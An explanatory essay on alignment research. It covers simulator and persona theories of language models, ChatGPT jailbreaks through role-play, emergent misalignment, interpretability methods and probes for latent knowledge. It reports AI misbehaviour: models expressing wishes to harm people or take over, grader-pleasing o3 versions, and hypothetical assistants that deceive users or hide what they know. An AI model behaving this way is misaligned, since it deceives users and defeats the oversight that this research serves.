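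Much of the early discussion of ChatGPT on LessWrong was about how easily users could get it to break character. Within two days of its release, Zvi Mowshowitz had collected examples in "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day". In many of them, users got round its refusals by asking for fiction or role-play. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman responded in "Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking" by asking the model to play a second character, a security-minded Eliezer Yudkowsky, who decided which prompts were safe to pass on to the chatbot.

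Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with a large following among Forum readers, connected ChatGPT to janus's theory in January 2023. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that ChatGPT was still only a simulator, which human feedback had restricted to one character, the Helpful, Harmless and Honest Assistant. He had previously thought that its training had turned it into something like an oracle or a genie. Alexander thought that ChatGPT said it was a language model because it had been rewarded for saying so, although the statement happened to be true. If OpenAI had rewarded it for claiming to be Darth Vader, he thought, it would have done so just as fluently.

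Alexander did not find this especially comforting, because a harmless simulator might still simulate a dangerous agent. Even a character devoted to helping might seize power to help people who don't want its help. He wasn't sure alignment researchers could learn anything from janus's picture that they couldn't learn by thinking about agents directly.

### Is "simulator" the right word?

One commenter on the Forum complained that the theory explains very little, because whatever remark GPT-4 makes, the explanation is that it was simulating somebody who would make it. The complaint is fair if "simulacrum" is supposed to describe a mechanism inside the network. But janus's post said almost nothing about mechanisms, and janus called its claims mostly obvious and uncontroversial in a later review.

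*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) raised a deeper objection, that the difficulty of predicting internet text does not stop at human intelligence. Somewhere online there is probably a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

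Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, built on this in a critical review of "Simulators". He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out its state moment by moment, and doubted that GPT-4 works like that. He had also seen readers draw bad conclusions from the post. Some assumed that language models could never outdo the people they imitate, and others that developers could safely scale up a pure simulator indefinitely.

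Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, accepted the point of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* and agreed that janus might have picked a better word, but he thought Habryka had missed what mattered. Davis argued that training on prediction lets developers copy intelligence out of data, which would have sounded absurd in 2014, and that the result fits none of Bostrom's categories. A separate word for the assistant that people talk to is useful, whatever one calls the network.

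On Charlie Steiner's reading, the text is what is being simulated, and the network is the rule that takes it from one state to the next. The theory doesn't require the network to contain a miniature Earth or person. Habryka replied that almost any system that runs in steps would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Steiner answered that AlphaZero, shown the opening of one of Magnus Carlsen's chess games, would not go on to play like Carlsen. Unlike a language model, it learned to play winning moves rather than to continue whatever it is given.

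On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute the theory, but the theory supports fewer predictions than its enthusiasts wanted. It works best for a purely pretrained model, whose output can be predicted by identifying what probably produced the text so far and expecting more of the same. That method fails for the list of primes, because the model can't do what the author did.

### The character that nobody finished writing

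By 2025 hardly anyone used purely pretrained models, and attention had moved from the simulator to the most famous character it simulates, the helpful AI assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had asked their models to play a character who barely existed. When developers first set up the assistant, the training data contained no such character to imitate, and their description left most of its personality blank. Models filled the gaps with whatever people wrote about AI. As text about chatbots spread online, each generation of models learned how to behave partly from accounts of earlier ones.

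This raised the possibility that the Forum's members, who had spent years describing in detail how an AI might betray its makers, were making such behavior more likely. In the comments, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic doubted that such writing has much effect, because he thought post-training shapes a model's character far more than any body of text in pretraining. Janus thought an alignment method would be hopelessly brittle if it failed whenever a model read about misalignment.

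Janus worried more about how developers correct what a model has learned, and gave the example of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. If developers punish a later model for every mention of Sydney, it may keep the knowledge but learn to hide it, and it could start hiding other things too. Janus preferred to teach the model what had happened and why it need not behave the same way. In a comment under *the void*, nostalgebraist similarly urged developers to be honest with the character about its origins and to write it a full personality, from which helpfulness would follow.

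A 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues gives nostalgebraist's concern some support. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So post-training does not completely remove the influence of these descriptions, although we can't tell from this result how much ordinary discussion of AI risk contributes.

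### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic gave the idea a more testable form in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting janus, nostalgebraist and several others with its main parts. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, you predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

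Their best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Betley's team trained models to slip security flaws into code when users asked for help with simple programming. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. On the persona account, the training examples were evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a non-malicious one to plant such a flaw. One example raises the probability to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%.

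The same reasoning explains a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers keep the insecure code but change the user's message so that it asks for insecure code. Both kinds of character would now comply, so the example is no evidence of malice, and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act, without learning to bully as a child praised for real bullying would.

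Researchers have also found signs of this inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where one pattern of activations grew stronger after training of this kind. Amplifying the pattern made misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. It also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training drew on a character type the model had already learned.

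A LessWrong commenter objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Careless but decent programmers write most insecure code, so if the models had stayed friendly, that too would have looked like persona selection. Marks replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate. He also cited a follow-up experiment in which models trained to use obsolete names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. The commenter conceded that this was harder to explain away. But the objection does expose a weakness, because the result of the calculation above depends on the factor of ten, which the theory does not specify in advance.

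### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network has no aims and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs.

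They also describe an intermediate case, in which a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would deceive its users, and someone who checked each character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

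The experiments so far count against both the view that a language model is simply an agent and the view that it only simulates agents. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file. An agent with stable aims of its own would presumably have shown some sign of them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss, where heads would lead to a harmless problem about dice and tails to a request to help poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model underneath gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. A pure predictor should not favour heads, so Alexander's claim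 that GPT can only simulate looks too strong for later models.

Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the persona account further. Marks and colleagues accept that it might teach a model to pursue goals in ways unrelated to any character learned in pretraining, though they had not noticed their account becoming less reliable during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2026, is more pessimistic, even assuming the account is right about current models. The training data contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so a model that becomes superintelligent through reinforcement learning must extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would value. The essay argues that endless training on programming and mathematics problems is unlikely to lead the model to the values a human would reach by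 growing wiser.

Commenters replied that a character's motives need not change suddenly when its abilities pass some threshold, and that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. One also suggested that developers need only align a human-level AI researcher, which could then help align its successors. The first reply assumes that the character's motives were already sound, and existing tests may not show whether they were. For instance, the late versions of o3 that sided with their grader could have learned a drive unlike anything in pretraining, or they could have been playing a familiar human character, the student who works only for the grade.

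## Can researchers read how a network computes and what it knows?

A model whose learned goal is its grader's approval could give the same answers as one that only simulates a character with that goal. To tell them apart, researchers need to look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from a network's weights and activations what it is computing.

An obvious starting point is the individual neuron, one of the units whose activations make up a layer. In image models, researchers had found neurons that respond to one recognizable feature, such as a curve. But many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated a likely cause, which they called superposition. A network can store more features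 than it has dimensions if it lets the features overlap.

### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model squeezes a list of feature values, x, into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. The bias b shifts the readings, and ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, counting errors on important features more heavily. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its sparsity is the probability that it is zero.

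The researchers gave the network five features to store in two dimensions. When every feature was always on, the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and didn't store the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

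Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose each direction has length 1 and only the first feature is on, with a value of 1. The readings are then 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the two false signals but also lowers the true one to 0.69. The scheme can fail when two features are on together. If the first and third are both on, each gives a reading of only 0.19 before the bias, while the second, which is off, gives 0.62. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are on together only about 8% of the time, so the network gains more from the extra storage than it loses to such errors.

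The change between dropping a feature and storing it is abrupt. Take two equally important features that compete for one dimension, each on with probability p. A network can keep one and always guess the average value of the other, or it can store them in opposite directions and make mistakes only when both are on. With no bias in the second case, the expected errors are:

- keep one feature: p/3 − p²/4
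- store both: p²/3

Storing both is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At that value, the better arrangement switches abruptly from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in their formulas and in the networks they trained. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that in larger toy models with 1,000 features, the lengths of the feature directions clustered around 1 or 0, so the networks either stored a feature or left it out.

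Networks can also calculate with overlapping features. Computing the absolute value of a number normally takes two neurons, but a network with 40 neurons learned to do it for more than 40 numbers once the numbers were sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably occur in real networks. They were much less sure about the pentagons, which they thought might be partly a quirk of their model.

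### Sparse autoencoders

They cared about superposition because of safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could start to show that it contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. They could get such a list by building networks without superposition, but those networks would probably perform worse. They could also train a network normally and untangle its features afterwards.

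Most later work took the second route, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then rebuilds the activations from that list as x̂. In its basic form, its training minimizes:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most of z at zero, in the hope that each nonzero number stands for one feature. Early versions found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small models, and AI companies later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

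Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results on practical tasks. Researchers usually compare them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them in conditions that ought to favour them, including scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team gave basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

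There is also reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial activations made by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might have taken as a success.

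The same team then fixed parts of some autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. In one version, the feature directions could still move some way from their random starting points, so it may have learned something useful. But it scored nearly the same on the standard tests as a fully trained autoencoder.

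The tests vary in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the standard test suite and advised researchers to drop two of them. Under some settings, both gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. On several measures, repeating the training with a different random seed changed which of four similar designs scored best. This makes it hard to tell whether a new design is an improvement.

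Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends. For example, a sparse autoencoder revealed the pattern in GPT-4o that grew stronger as the model became misaligned. A linear probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples of a concept somebody already has in mind. The debate over practical tasks also continues. A September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cites a new paper called "Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines".

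### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Researchers also want to know what a network does with its features. By 2022 they had published several explanations of how small parts of networks work, mostly with a separate check for each. That December, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general test. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations could be swapped between inputs without hurting the network's performance. The test makes those swaps and measures how much of the performance remains.

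The post gives a small example in which a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and a further part, C, make no difference. Suppose that the network is processing (5, 6, 7), and the researchers also have its activations for (8, 0, 4):

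- A can take its activation from the other input, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- B cannot, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- D can, because each input has at least one number greater than 3.
- C can take its activation from any input at all.

If the hypothesis is right, the permitted swaps should not change the network's performance. The full procedure works backwards from the output. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on whatever that part is supposed to represent, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. A single run can therefore combine pieces of many inputs. A score of 100% means the network performs as well as before, and 0% means it does no better than if someone had shuffled the correct labels.

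Redwood tried this on a small network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a sequence, supply the information the network needs to answer. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that the parentheses are nested correctly throughout. The second claim specified where the first two heads get their information, and the third claim did the same for the remaining head.

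| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

Scores fell as the hypotheses became more specific, because more specific hypotheses allow more swaps and so can fail in more ways. The full version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The second trial concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a phrase it has seen before. If "Dursley" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and copies the "ley" that followed it. In the standard account, a head in the first layer tags each token with the token before it, and the induction head searches for a tag that matches the current token. Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that this account recovered only 35% of what the induction heads contributed to performance.

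The researchers improved the score by letting the heads compare the last three tokens instead of one and by allowing for other first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. One revised hypothesis reached 91% but left the workings of several heads unexplained. The researchers preferred a more specific one that reached 86%.

### What a high score means

A high score does not prove a hypothesis. The claim that every part of the network matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them the network detects. A network may also combine a rule of thumb with a second mechanism that restrains the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, an explanation that omits the second mechanism can score better than it should.

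Low scores are also hard to interpret. A few months later, one of Redwood's researchers admitted not knowing whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some details missing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, liked the method but worried that it set the bar too high.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) place causal scrubbing within causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complicated one. The theory also covers sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods. Its basic requirement is that changing a part of the network should have the effect that the simple model predicts. In Redwood's example, a researcher could run the network on (8, 0, 4) but give A its activation from (1, 2, 9). Neither condition would then hold, so D should switch from true to false. Causal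 scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, so it never checks whether the answer changes when the hypothesis predicts it should.

Few researchers took up the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, wrote in a later review that it was mainly useful for showing how incomplete the explanations were, which helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of large models, and advised researchers to judge their tools by whether they help with some other task. Another commenter was more positive after finding that a published account of how small networks do modular arithmetic passed the test quite well.

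*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports the kind of evaluation that Shlegeris recommended. The researchers built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

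### Finding what a model knows

For some purposes, researchers would only need to know whether a model believes what it says. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Its example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, so the owner still sees a diamond on the screen. The AI may know about the theft, but if the owner rewards reports that look right, training could teach it to say that the diamond is safe.

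*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding a model's knowledge in its activations without using any correct answers. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers write out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the last word alone does not separate the two groups.

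A linear probe then converts each version's activations into a probability that the statement is true. For the "Yes" version, x⁺, and the "No" version, x⁻, its training minimizes:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless, and the second term raises its loss to 0.25. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. The formula does not determine which of the two should be 1, so the probe sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their main tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

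CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five of the six models tested, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly. The average leaves out the sixth model, which had already trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information in the activations.

The most promising result came from prompts that began with wrong answers to other questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But this was only a small test of the idea, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models.

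In a companion post on the Alignment Forum, Burns explained why this might work even for AI systems that know more than people do. He expected few features in a model to be as consistent as truth. One such feature might represent what the model believes, and another what a typical human would say. If there were only a handful of these features, a little extra evidence might be enough to identify the one that represents the model's beliefs.

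### Other features pass the same test

Critics soon questioned whether CCS finds knowledge. In 2023 the researcher Fabien Roger found that on most of the datasets, more than 20 probes pointing in completely different directions were about as accurate as the one CCS chose. Because all of them tracked the correct answers fairly well, CCS could still have been detecting truth, but the result showed that it had not found the one place where a model stores it.

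Later that year, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) raised a more serious problem. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, without learning anything about truth. If the question has the property, the probe assigns 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

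That proof does not show that CCS would find such a probe in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. When they added irrelevant words to the questions at random, the probe often learned to detect those words. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, it could learn to detect her opinion. This complicates Burns's plan, because a model that can simulate many characters may represent many sets of beliefs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to CCS's assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature will be knowledge.

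Roger later joined Anthropic and helped to supervise a broader test of such methods, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). It compared CCS with other ways of getting true answers from a model without correct labels for the task. Some of these used easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what was learned would carry over to hard ones. The team tested the methods on two Llama 3.1 models, using data made difficult in ways that might occur in real use.

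In some of the data, another feature was more prominent than truth. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. In other tests, the training data contained few or no examples of what the methods had to detect, such as malicious sequences of computer commands. The methods did poorly on the commands even when half of the examples were malicious, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer. They often did worse when malicious examples were rarer.

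The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes sometimes helped, as did training CCS partly on easy questions with known answers, but no method did well on all the challenges.

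Canavan and colleagues worried most that such failures could go unnoticed. A company might use one of these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. The company would have no correct answers to check the results against, so it might not learn that the method had failed until after the harm had occurred.
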